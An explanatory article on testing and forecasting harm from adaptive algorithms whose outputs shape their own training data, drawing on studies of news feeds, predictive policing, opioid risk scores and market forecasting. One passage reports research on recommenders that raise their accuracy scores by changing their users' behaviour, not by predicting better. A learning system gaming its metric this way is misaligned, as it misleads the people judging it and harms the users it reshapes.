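# Testing and Forecasting Harm from Algorithms That Learn from Their Own Outputs

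## How algorithms come to learn from their own outputs

An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new data after release, and its behaviour changes as a result. Social media feeds work this way, as do many systems that set prices, allocate patrols or suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. Often part of the new data exists only because of the algorithm's earlier outputs. For example, a reader clicks on a story that the feed showed her, or an officer records an offence on a street where the software sent him. This creates a feedback loop, in which an algorithm's outputs change the data that it or its successor later learns from.

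The part that learns is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data, and how often this happens varies enormously. *Monolith* (2022), which describes a commercial recommendation system, argues for updating as often as possible to improve performance, while a lender might refit a credit model once a year. Slow retraining does not remove the loop. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes what goes wrong in live systems at Google and elsewhere, and warns that loops are harder to detect when models update rarely and the effects build up gradually. Those effects are a form of drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in the system's own behaviour.

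### One turn of the loop

A news feed that ranks stories by clicks can learn from its own outputs. On Monday, its model estimates how likely each reader is to click on each story, and the feed puts the likeliest at the top. Readers can click only on stories the feed shows them, so Monday's log holds plenty of evidence about the promoted stories and hardly any about the rest. Overnight, the operator retrains the model on a dataset that includes Monday's log, so Monday's choices affect Tuesday's ranking. Real feeds use richer signals than clicks. According to Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the "For You" feed on X ranks posts by reactions that a model predicts from each user's past likes, replies, time spent, blocks and mutes. Most of those signals are also responses to something the platform had shown.

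Suppose a city has one inspector and two districts, A and B. Each morning a model picks a district at random, with probability proportional to the number of violations on file for it. The inspector goes there and files any violations she finds. Any violations in the other district go unrecorded that day, and the model uses the updated file to pick the next morning's district.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this arrangement for police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They modelled the file as an urn of coloured balls. At each step they draw a ball, send an officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the officer observes a crime. When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, with a distribution that depends only on the records in the urn at the start,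 and no amount of patrolling reveals that the districts are alike. When the rates are 10% in district A and 11% in district B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100% with probability 1, although B has only about 52% of the crime. The model is simplified, but its simplifications favour the software, since officers discover crime at exactly the true rate wherever they go.

The last example is a text model. Engineers collect web pages, train a model on them and release it. People use the model to write or edit new pages, the next automated crawl of the web collects those pages, and engineers train a successor on them. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT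 in November 2022, the share was over one-third.

That larger figure is uncertain because only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and the Pew Research Center, which ran the study, notes in its methodology that these are not a random subset of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in samples from early 2021, well before ChatGPT, which gives a rough estimate of its false-alarm rate. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled the Internet Archive instead and classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The agreement between the two studies is only partly reassuring, because both used detectors from the same company, Pangram.

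The use of em dashes illustrates this loop. Journalists and academics use them a lot, and models trained on their writing use them more than people typically do. Bestvater and colleagues counted em dashes on pages published since ChatGPT's release and found about 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in early 2026. The next generation of models will train on those pages. We can't tell from these counts whether those models will use even more em dashes, or whether the loop will degrade anything more important than punctuation, a concern known as model collapse.

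### Drift from outside and drift from within

The inputs to all of these systems would drift somewhat even if nobody acted on their outputs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a crash-prediction algorithm trained on summer data and then used in snow, a change the algorithm did not cause. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes.

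A news feed can change the data it learns from in two ways. First, it can change who is in the audience. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories, for example, may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. This changes P(x), the distribution of inputs. Second, it can change what a given reader will click on, which changes P(y|x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. For instance, seeing a false story makes it seem more accurate to people, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories.

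Either change can raise the system's test scores even if the system has not improved. If a developer judges a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, a higher score alone does not show whether the predictions got better or the readers who remain became easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard raising the score in the second way as a kind of cheating in news recommendation, since the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it.

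*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that standard drift detectors raise an alarm when the data change but do not show whether the model's own predictions caused the change. The paper proposes a detector meant to distinguish self-caused drift from outside drift. It was tested on artificial data streams and on three datasets into which the researchers had inserted self-caused drift, but not on a live platform.

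Whether the system itself caused the drift matters because the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. That is the right remedy for the crash predictor, which needs winter data. But when the system caused the change, retraining makes it learn from the effects of its own outputs again. Both kinds of drift tend to occur together on a live system, so a feed's data after an election will reflect both the election and what the feed showed people about it.

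### Direct loops and loops through people

In a direct loop, the output itself becomes training data. Text models are the clearest case, since the sentences they generate go into the corpus used to train their successors. In a human-mediated loop, the output changes what people do, and their behaviour becomes the data. For example, a news feed affects which stories people click on, and its algorithm then learns from those clicks. Similarly, algorithms that predict house prices can move the market and then learn from the prices they helped to set. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) uses the housing example to illustrate what the technical literature calls performative prediction.

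The inspection programme is closer to the direct kind. In the urn model, nobody changes their behaviour, and the visits only determine which records exist. Sculley and colleagues also call this case "direct", a term they use for any model that influences the selection of its own future training data. But once shopkeepers start tidying up because an inspector has visited, there is a second loop that runs through people's behaviour. The text model isn't purely direct either, because somebody decides which of its outputs to publish and how much to edit them. Kolt and colleagues describe a less obvious route, in which workers hired to label training data sometimes hand the job to another AI model.

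Some feedback loops involve more than one system. Sculley and colleagues call these loops hidden, and describe a web page where one model chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. Improving either model changes what users click on, and therefore the data the other learns from. The systems can also belong to different companies. For example, trades based on one investment firm's stock-market model can change the prices on which a rival's model trains. A team that tests its own model in isolation is unlikely to find such a loop.

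A tester can run a direct loop entirely on a computer by repeatedly generating outputs and training the model on them. Testing a human-mediated loop also requires assumptions about how people respond, and the result can depend on them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) simulates a recommender that retrains after every round, and assumes that its recommendations pull each user's interests slightly towards what it recommends. Interests polarised in the simulation, as users who started out keen on an item became keener and those who started out lukewarm lost interest. Different assumptions about users might have produced a different result.

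### Loops that amplify and loops that damp

An amplifying loop enlarges a change that enters it, and a damping loop shrinks it. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, but other writers use "negative feedback loop" to mean a harmful one, a confusion that Pagan and colleagues document. Amplification can be welcome or unwelcome, depending on what is amplified. The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 came from an amplifying loop. People sold quickly, trading algorithms sold in response, and investors lost billions of dollars within minutes. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, find the same mechanism in the growth of the Black Lives Matter protests in 2020. Ranking algorithms promoted the movement's hashtags, journalists responded to the attention, and more people turned up and posted.

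Damping loops are often the purpose of a system. When a collision alarm works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash does not happen. Krueger and colleagues call such predictions self-refuting and count this as a desirable case of an algorithm changing its own data. But the records now show dangerous situations that ended without a crash, and carelessly retraining the model on them could teach it that those situations were safe.

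A loop can also correct an error that would otherwise persist. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the recommender began by underestimating one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As users responded to recommendations, their records came to reflect their real interests, and the error shrank towards zero. Correcting such errors is the usual reason for building adaptive systems. However, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a study of models whose past outputs enter later training data, found that retraining a deployed model can make it more useful while amplifying its biases.

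A feedback loop amplifies less when more of the data comes from outside it. Ensign and colleagues extended their urn model to include crimes that residents report, which enter the data regardless of where police patrol. In the example of the 10% and 11% districts, district A should get about 48% of the patrols in proportion to crime. Their formula gives it 46% when residents' reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, 38% when discoveries have nine-tenths of the weight, and zero when there are no reports. Outside data therefore greatly weaken the runaway feedback but don't quite remove it. Deterrence could also counter it if offences fall where patrols are frequent and rise where they are absent, but the simple urn model omits this effect.

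Whether feedback amplifies or damps is only a rough guide to whether a system is stable. Amplifying feedback is certain to produce instability only in linear systems, where effects stay proportional to causes, and a damping loop can still oscillate. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether the system settles, and whether the state it settles in is desirable. One of their simulations had 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size, the second less interested on average in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to the groups already present. After 10,000 steps the second group had fallen from 504 users to 89, where it stayed. The outcome was stable but bad for the second group, even though there was no initial shortage of its users for the loop to amplify.

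### The call for a science of joint behaviour

Sculley and colleagues, writing as engineers, noted early on that live systems often influence their own behaviour, which makes it hard to predict before release what a model will do. Matias and Wright presented this as a problem for regulators and the public in a review for the Social Science Research Council, which describes adaptive algorithms as ones "whose interactions with human behavior cannot yet be reliably predicted or assessed".

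They also argue that the standard test, for bias, does not suit these algorithms. Testing for bias makes sense for a system that should judge each case impartially, but a popularity ranking is closer to a reflection of what its users do. When people clicked on stolen intimate photographs on Reddit in 2014, the ranking showed the pictures to more people, as it was built to do. Promoting stolen pictures of men equally would not have made it any better. The same goes for a Chicago police list that steered officers towards people who already had more contact with the police.

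Matias and Wright name several recurring patterns, including "reinforcing", where a personalised system makes people more consistent with their own past, and "herding", where popular things become more popular because the system displays their popularity. They acknowledge that nobody yet fully understands how these patterns arise, so interventions can misfire. In 2012, Instagram restricted searches for material on self-harm and eating disorders, but the people promoting it adapted and gained popularity.

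Matias returned to the subject in a *Nature* comment, *Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together* (2023), written while a court case was pending over whether YouTube's recommendations had helped to radicalise the killers of a student, Nohemi Gonzalez. According to a University of Auckland summary, he called for a science that would classify, explain and forecast the collective patterns of human and algorithm behaviour, and would work with affected communities on ways to prevent harm. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues similarly called for a "new sociology of humans and machines" in *Human-machine social systems* (2024), arguing that collective outcomes cannot be deduced from the behaviour of either side alone. Their review covers examples such as trading bots and Wikipedia editors but excludes recommender systems.

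Matias and Wright acknowledge that some scholars think general knowledge about how to change algorithm behaviour may be unattainable. If those scholars are right, a tester can still learn about one system in one setting, but will have to start almost from scratch with the next.

In either case, the work follows roughly the same order. The tester maps the loop and chooses a harm measure, a quantity whose rise over time would count as harm. She establishes what she can from stored data, calculates where repeated retraining would lead, and simulates the algorithm together with its users. If questions remain, she runs experiments with real people, and she keeps monitoring the algorithm after release. The safety claim comes last because it depends on all these steps.

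## Mapping the loop and stating the harm to test for

A map of a feedback loop has to include the people as well as the software. *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* (Biswas, She and Kang, 2023) proposes a framework with five parts. A model makes a prediction from data about people. A decision-maker, which may be a person or an automatic rule, acts on the prediction. The environment has a state, which covers everything relevant about the population at a given moment. A transition function describes how the state changes after each decision, including any assumptions about how people respond. A projection function picks out the part of the state that the model can observe.

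Write s for the state, g for the projection function, M for the model, D for the decision-maker and f for the transition function. One turn of the loop at time t then has three steps:

- The model observes x(t) = g(s(t)).
- The decision-maker chooses d(t) = D(M(x(t))).
- The population moves to s(t+1) = f(s(t), d(t)).

Occasionally the operator also sets aside some of the observed data and retrains M on it. Biswas and colleagues treat f as deterministic for simplicity, though they think a version with randomness would usually be more realistic.

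### An overdose risk score

Their worked example is NarxCare, commercial software that gives American patients an overdose risk score from 0 to 999. Every US state keeps a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids, and doctors and pharmacists can see the score when they look up a patient. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 of the 54 state and territorial prescription monitoring programmes have adopted NarxCare.

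The state here includes how much pain each patient is in, but the projection function leaves that out. *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100* (Khan, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a weighted measure of a patient's prescription drug use. Suppose a doctor prescribes too little, which could easily happen because people metabolise drugs at very different rates (varying up to 17-fold, according to Biswas and colleagues). The patient is still in pain, so she tries a second doctor and a third. These visits raise her score, and the next doctor or pharmacist sees the higher score and refuses her. This leaves her with more pain and more reason to look elsewhere.

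This loop works without retraining, because the same model returns a higher score when the patient's record changes. If the vendor later refits the model on records that past refusals partly shaped, that will create a second, slower loop.

The evidence for the links is uneven. Biswas and colleagues suggest that under-treated patients may visit more doctors, but they offer no data. The next link, from more doctors to a higher score, has better support because the company says its software flags patients who use several doctors or pharmacies. But the company keeps the weights secret, so outsiders can't tell how much an extra doctor adds to the score.

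*A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best source for the link from score to refusal. It cites studies in which some providers used prescription-monitoring data to justify refusing treatment, or even to discharge patients. Those studies concern the underlying data, and McElfresh and colleagues only infer that the score will have the same effect. The vendor's marketing material presents the score as a way to raise awareness, not as a basis for clinical decisions, but its user guides contradict this by recommending specific actions for each range of scores. In a 2021 court case, a senior pharmacy director worried that pharmacists might make "knee-jerk" decisions from the score alone. This testimony is informed, but it doesn't show how often such decisions happen.

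The whole loop is therefore a plausible hypothesis. The map is still useful because it shows that the first link to check is what patients do after a refusal. It also suggests where data will be missing, since an unfilled prescription may leave no trace in a database of dispensed drugs.

### Which part of the system the loop changes

The framework puts every human response into one transition function. Pagan and colleagues offer a finer classification, based on which part of the pipeline a decision alters, and tie each type to a form of bias. Representation bias means that the data do not reflect the population. Measurement bias means that the recorded figures are a worse stand-in for the real quantity in some groups than in others. Historical bias means that the data accurately describe a world shaped by earlier unfair treatment.

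| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | A voice assistant works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it | Representation |
| Individual | The people themselves | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions | Historical |
| Feature | What the model observes about them | A borrower repays a loan, and her credit score rises | Measurement |
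| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A hiring algorithm learns only about the skills of people the firm hired | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default likelier | Measurement |

For the overdose score, the type of loop determines whether the vendor could stop it by removing an input. If extra visits to doctors change only the patient's record, the loop is a feature loop, and the vendor could stop it by dropping the number of doctors from the inputs. But if untreated pain drives the patient to street drugs, her real risk of overdose rises, which makes it an individual loop. Removing an input would not stop that loop and would make the score less accurate. Both loops could also operate at once. Pagan and colleagues show how lending could contain all five types of loop.

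The classification covered every example when it was checked against 24 papers. This is decent evidence that it is useful, although a new kind of system might need another row.

### When the map leaves out a response

Suppose, for illustration, that each new doctor adds 50 points to the overdose score and that doctors refuse to prescribe to anyone above 500. A patient starts at 420 with an inadequate prescription. If the tester assumes that she puts up with the pain, her score stays at 420 and the system looks safe. If she instead tries two more doctors, her score reaches 520 and she gets no medication. The model and the threshold are the same in both cases, so testing the software alone would not reveal the difference.

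There was a real omission of this kind in school choice. In many cities, families rank high schools and a central mechanism assigns the places. In 2009, researchers proposed a tool to help families by predicting how a student would do at each school, based on earlier students' results. They had considered students and parents, but not that schools could respond too. A school that does not want struggling students could give less support to the ones it has. Their results would fall, and the tool would stop recommending the school to similar students in later years. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers noticed this loop only about 15 years after the proposal.

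Ionescu and colleagues recommend data-flow diagrams, in which circles stand for processes, boxes for people and stored data, and arrows for the movement of data. A feedback loop appears as a closed path of arrows. They say the school loop is glaringly obvious in the diagram, but they already knew about the loop when they drew it, so this is weak evidence that drawing would have revealed it. The result also comes from an economic model, so it is unclear whether real schools behave this way. The diagram probably helps most by prompting people to ask what each person or organisation on it could gain by acting differently.

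They also suggest keeping a dated log of design changes beside the diagram. Boston adopted one matching mechanism in 1999, replaced it in 2005 because it rewarded families for misreporting their preferences, and changed the system again in 2013. A finding about how families behaved in 2004 might not apply to any later version.

Another easy mistake is to draw the decision-maker as a fixed rule. *Feedback loops in machine learning* (Bauer, Heigl and colleagues, 2023) studied models that update continuously while people can override them. It found evidence that overrides can stop a discriminatory model from correcting itself, and can even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory. A map with an automatic threshold in place of the human would miss both effects. Instagram's restrictions on self-harm searches likewise did not account for users adapting.

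### Choosing a harm measure

After mapping the loop, the tester has to choose a harm measure. For the overdose score, Biswas and colleagues suggest tracking the percentage of people in a given neighbourhood who are denied a prescription. If it gradually rises past a threshold, those people are at risk. This is a good start, but a usable measure has to specify the quantity, the group, the time span and the tolerance limit in advance. For example, the tester could specify that among patients in this district who were taking prescribed opioids for long-term pain in January, the share with untreated pain must not rise by more than 3 percentage points within 24 months.

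The example treats untreated pain, rather than denied prescriptions, as the harm to test for because some refusals are correct. It also avoids the programme operators' measure of success, a fall in overdose deaths, because deaths could fall while many legitimate patients suffer. The Veterans Health Administration handled this better with STORM, its tool for predicting overdose and suicide. A study protocol named the outcomes in advance, including overdoses, suicide-related events, accidents and the number of case reviews that staff carried out.

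The group should consist of the same people throughout, because a sampling loop can otherwise hide the harm. If 1,000 patients seek prescriptions in January and doctors refuse 100 of them, the refusal rate is 10%. Suppose that by December, 80 of those patients have given up asking and doctors refuse 92 of the remaining 920. The refusal rate is still 10%, but the share of the original 1,000 patients without a prescription has risen to 17.2%, or 172 people.

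The time span has to be long enough for the loop to repeat several times. For the overdose score, that means several rounds of appointments, or longer if the concern is what the model will learn when the vendor refits it.

The tolerance limit is the hardest part. Biswas and colleagues call for "dynamic tolerance limits" that apply to how a system changes over time, but they leave the details to future research. One option is to limit the rate of increase as well as the level. If the share of patients with untreated pain climbs steadily from 6% to 12% in a year, it stays below a fixed ceiling of 15% but will reach it in another six months at that pace. The limit also has to allow for chance. If the true rate is 10%, a random sample of 200 patients will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, so a 3-point limit would sometimes trigger an alarm when nothing had changed. Statistics can't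 determine how much untreated pain is acceptable, so someone has to decide that, preferably with the patients involved and before the results come in.

### Six patterns to look for

A tester who does not know what harm to expect can start from the six patterns that Matias and Wright describe. Their review gives no formulas for these patterns, so the quantities in this table are proposals.

| Pattern | What happens | A quantity to track |
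|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Personalisation makes people more consistent with their past | Average overlap between the topics a user reads this month and those she read in her first month |
| Herding | Popular things become more popular | Share of all views that go to the most-viewed 1% of items |
| Suppressing | An algorithm hides opportunities or views from some groups | Share of qualified women who see a job advertisement, divided by the share of qualified men |
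| Clustering | An algorithm treats people with similar behaviour as a group and connects them | Share of new members of known hate groups who arrived through a recommendation |
| Dividing | Groups grow more separate and more hostile | Share of friendly replies that cross party lines, alongside survey ratings of the other side |
| Optimizing | A market algorithm steers people against their own interests | Drivers' hourly pay after costs, including unpaid waiting time |

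A rise or fall in one of these quantities isn't harmful by itself. Herding helped the Black Lives Matter movement, clustering can connect people who share a medical condition, and suppression can limit lies that aim to stop people from voting. The quantities can also change for harmless reasons, such as when a reader's topics overlap more from month to month because she has found a hobby. The tester therefore has to say which group would be worse off and why, and compare the figure with what would have happened without the algorithm.

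### Whether bias testing has a place

The table measures suppression by comparing two groups, which is close to what many people mean by a bias test. Matias and Wright object to such tests, writing that adaptive algorithms "cannot be tested for bias". Whether they are right depends largely on what the test measures.

A test might compare error rates between groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, which wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Measuring such a gap requires a correct answer to compare with each prediction, and a popularity ranking has none, so its errors can't be measured this way. But a test can also compare outcomes, such as how often each group sees an advertisement, which requires only a count for each group.

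Taken literally, Matias and Wright's claim is too strong, because their own review includes examples of outcome gaps in adaptive systems. They cite research on advertising markets that learned to show fewer job and housing opportunities to women and people of colour, and on ride-hailing prices that were higher in non-white neighbourhoods. They also recommend field experiments to audit algorithms.

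It is more convincing as a warning against testing only once. Bauer and colleagues found that an unbiased model can become discriminatory, so a clean result on release day may not last. Pagan and colleagues tracked gaps between groups over thousands of steps, though only in simulation. Evidence from live systems is thinner. Baumann's list of real cases includes policing software that disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but it gives findings for each system without repeated measurements over time. Repeating the test would partly fix this problem, though a widening gap would still not show whether the algorithm had caused it.

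In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of how the overdose score performed for different groups of patients, so even the first measurement was missing. STORM's developers had analyzed their own tool this way and found that it predicted less well for veterans who were older, non-white or female.

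## What stored data can and cannot show

After choosing a harm measure, the tester will usually start with existing data, since this is cheap and puts nobody at risk. For the overdose score, she could run the model on old prescription records and compare the scores with the overdoses that followed. A good result would show that the score predicts overdoses among patients whose doctors had never seen it, but not how well it predicts them once doctors refuse prescriptions because of it.

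In *Algometrics*, a theoretical paper about forecasting in financial markets, Schmitt (2026) distinguishes historical risk from deployment risk. Historical risk is a model's expected error on data gathered while it was not influencing events. Deployment risk is its expected error once people or software act on its outputs and change what happens. Schmitt calls the difference between the two the feedback gap. Other papers usually call deployment risk "performative risk", and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey this literature in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Both quantities measure prediction error, which is different from harm.

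### Why the history fits every strength of feedback

Let H stand for everything the forecaster knows, Y for the next outcome, and A for the action that somebody takes because of the forecast. In Schmitt's model,

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε

Here μ(H) is the expected outcome if nobody acts, ε is noise that averages zero, and β is how much one unit of action changes the outcome. For an investment fund, A could be the size of its order and β the effect of each unit ordered on the next price change.

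While the model was only monitoring the market, A was zero every day. The term βA was therefore also zero for any β, so the records follow Y = μ(H) + ε. Markets with β = 0 and β = −1 would produce the same distribution of records, so no analysis of those records can distinguish between the two markets.

Now suppose the fund starts trading according to a rule, A = π(H). The error of a forecast f(H) becomes f(H) − μ(H) − βπ(H) − ε. Squaring this and taking the average, written E, gives

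deployment risk = historical risk − 2β·E[π(H)(f(H) − μ(H))] + β²·E[π(H)²]

Deployment risk depends on β as long as the fund ever trades. If the forecast is as good as possible, so that f(H) = μ(H), the middle term disappears. With a noise variance of 0.25 and an average squared action of 1, deployment risk is then 0.25 + β². That is 0.25 if β is 0, 0.5 if β is 0.5, and 1.25 if β is −1. The historical risk is 0.25 in all three cases.

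New data collected under the existing decision process can't show what would happen if a model made the decisions. Baumann describes a test in "shadow mode", where a model makes predictions about live cases but nobody acts on them. In September 2022, the model listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless, and 22 of them used homelessness services over the following year. This is a fair test of prediction because the outcomes came after the model made its list. But the existing process still decided who received rental assistance, and only 12 people on the list received it. The test therefore can't show what would happen if the model allocated the assistance, so the researchers planned a randomised trial as the next stage.

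### How the better forecaster can become the worse one

Schmitt shows that historical risk may rank competing models in the wrong order. In his example, H has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the outcome is H plus noise with a variance of 0.25. A bold forecaster predicts H, while a cautious one predicts 0.25H. Their historical risks are 0.25 and 0.81, so a tester with only stored data would choose the bold one.

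After release, people trade on the forecast, and their trades push the outcome the other way. If α is the intensity of adoption and γ the strength of the push, a forecaster that predicts cH changes the outcome to H − γαcH plus noise. Its deployment risk is (c(1 + γα) − 1)² + 0.25. With γ = 1.35, the two forecasters compare as follows:

| Adoption (α) | Error of bold forecaster | Error of cautious forecaster |
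|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.444 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.48 |

At an adoption of 0.8, trades on the bold forecast push the outcome down by 1.08H. This slightly reverses the original signal, so the forecast misses by 1.08H plus noise. Trades on the cautious forecast push the outcome down by only 0.27H, to 0.73H, and the forecast misses by 0.48H. The cautious forecaster's error falls as adoption grows, but only because the trades move the outcome towards its forecast. In general, a forecaster that predicts cH, with c below 1, is more accurate than the bold one when γα exceeds (1 − c)/(1 + c).

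Schmitt links this to real markets, where trading strategies tend to lose predictive power after publication, and where many funds with similar strategies lost money together in August 2007. Both facts fit the mechanism, although a published strategy could also weaken because its original success was partly luck. His numbers are chosen to illustrate the reversal and aren't estimates for any market.

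### When stored data are good enough

Historical risk is a good guide if the model's actions are small or the world hardly responds to them. Schmitt gives a bound:

size of the feedback gap ≤ L × E[κ(H) × size of π(H)]

In this formula, κ(H) is the furthest that one unit of action can shift the distribution of outcomes, and L is the most that the error score can change when the outcome changes by one unit. L is 1 if the score is the absolute error. Suppose a small fund buys 200 shares on a typical day, and each share moves the price by at most $0.0001. The gap is then at most $0.02, which hardly matters if the forecasts are typically off by $1. If the fund grows a hundredfold, the limit rises to $2, and the historical figure is no longer reassuring. (The bound doesn't cover squared error unless outcomes have a limited range, because squared error grows ever more steeply.)

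The bound has no term for how sophisticated the model is. A simple rule that controls a lot of money can have a larger feedback gap than a sophisticated model that controls very little.

A tester has to get κ from somewhere other than the stored records. If the records contain no actions, they can't show how strongly the world responds to actions, so she can't use the records themselves to prove that they are good enough. She might know from other evidence that a fund is too small to move prices, or that forecasting rain doesn't cause it. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) derives a version of deployment risk that a developer can calculate from training data, but only if she already knows the form of the feedback.

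### Estimating feedback from logs

Feedback can be measured when the actions vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If the fund randomises the size of its orders, days with large orders will otherwise resemble days with small ones, and an ordinary regression of Y on the features and A will estimate β. Schmitt proves that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. The estimate is much less precise when the actions barely vary.

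This result covers only short-term, linear feedback, and real feedback may be long-term and nonlinear. In many markets, the price impact of an order grows roughly with the square root of its size. If a one-unit order moves the price by 1 cent, a linear model predicts that a 100-unit order will move it by $1, but the actual change would be about 10 cents. The one-step model also assumes that the fund starts from the kind of history it saw before release. After a few months of trading, that history will be different and rivals may have adapted. Repeated retraining causes further changes that a one-step model leaves out.

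Logged data is sometimes enough to estimate the effect of a prediction, even if nobody designed the log as an experiment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies cases where a prediction affects the outcome of the person it concerns. In the earlier example of the lender whose interest rates affect defaults, the aim is to estimate what would happen to a borrower with given features if the lender assigned her a different prediction.

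If the lender didn't record its predictions, replacing the old model causes an error that better training on the old data can't remove. When the prediction has a linear effect of strength α, the extra squared error is α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If α is 0.5 and the predictions typically differ by 0.2, the extra squared error is 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.01. Old data are therefore a better guide to a small update than to a new model.

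Recording the predictions is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the old model always predicted x, and the outcome was always 3x. Perhaps the feature contributed x and the prediction contributed 2x, or perhaps the feature contributed all of it. If a new model predicts 0 for everyone, the outcome will be x in the first case and 3x in the second, yet both explanations fit the log perfectly. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors prove that this problem arises whenever the prediction is a fixed function of the features, unless something more is known about how the two affect the outcome. They identify three situations in which a log can separate the effects:

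- **The predictions contain randomness.** A company might add noise to protect privacy, for instance. People with the same features then receive different predictions, and the tester can compare their outcomes. The comparison only covers predictions that the old system had some chance of making.
- **The model is more complex than the world.** If the old model predicted x² and the outcome was x + 2x², a tester who knows that the feature's own effect is a straight line can attribute the 2x² to the prediction. If the feature's own effect is curved, this conclusion is wrong, and the log would not reveal the mistake.
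- **The predictions fall into categories.** If borrowers with a score of 700 or more count as low-risk, those at 699 and 701 are almost alike but receive different treatment. Comparing them shows the effect near 700. Extending it to borrowers at 600 requires the assumption that the prediction affects everyone equally.

The team tested these ideas on US Census data with simulated feedback, using 200,000 training examples. When the old predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, including them as an input made the new model worse than leaving them out. When the team added noise to the predictions, rounded them or used a more complex model, including them removed the extra error, and even a little noise was enough. Because the team wrote the feedback rule, the experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real logs satisfy them. The analysis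 also assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about and doesn't change who applies. The first assumption would fail for a news feed whose users share stories with each other.

### When data from after release mislead

Another option is to release the model and check its predictions against what happens next. The resulting data do reflect the model's influence, but high accuracy can be a sign of harm.

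*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though they benefited most from it because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

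Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treated everyone, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group were alive after six months. Under the new policy, 70 of the slow group are still alive at six months but only 20 of the fast group are, so 30 more people have died.

A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because the policy has widened the difference between the two groups.

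A calibration check, which tests whether predicted percentages match observed ones, would detect a problem here, since the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model on the new records, the model will predict 20% and the hospital will keep withholding the treatment. The predictions will then match the outcomes, so the check will no longer detect a problem even though the harm continues. In their simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was calibrated before release and stays calibrated afterwards has made no difference to outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

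A fall in accuracy can also be a sign that a model is helping, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. If extra care keeps the high-risk patients at home, the predictions will look wrong, and a hospital that judges the model by its accuracy might withdraw a useful programme.

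To interpret a change in AUC, the tester needs to know what the hospital did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through the possibilities:

| Who gets treatment after release | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
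| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. Few hospitals meet these assumptions, so the table is more useful as a warning about AUC than as a diagnostic tool. The researchers recommend comparing patients' outcomes in a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model.

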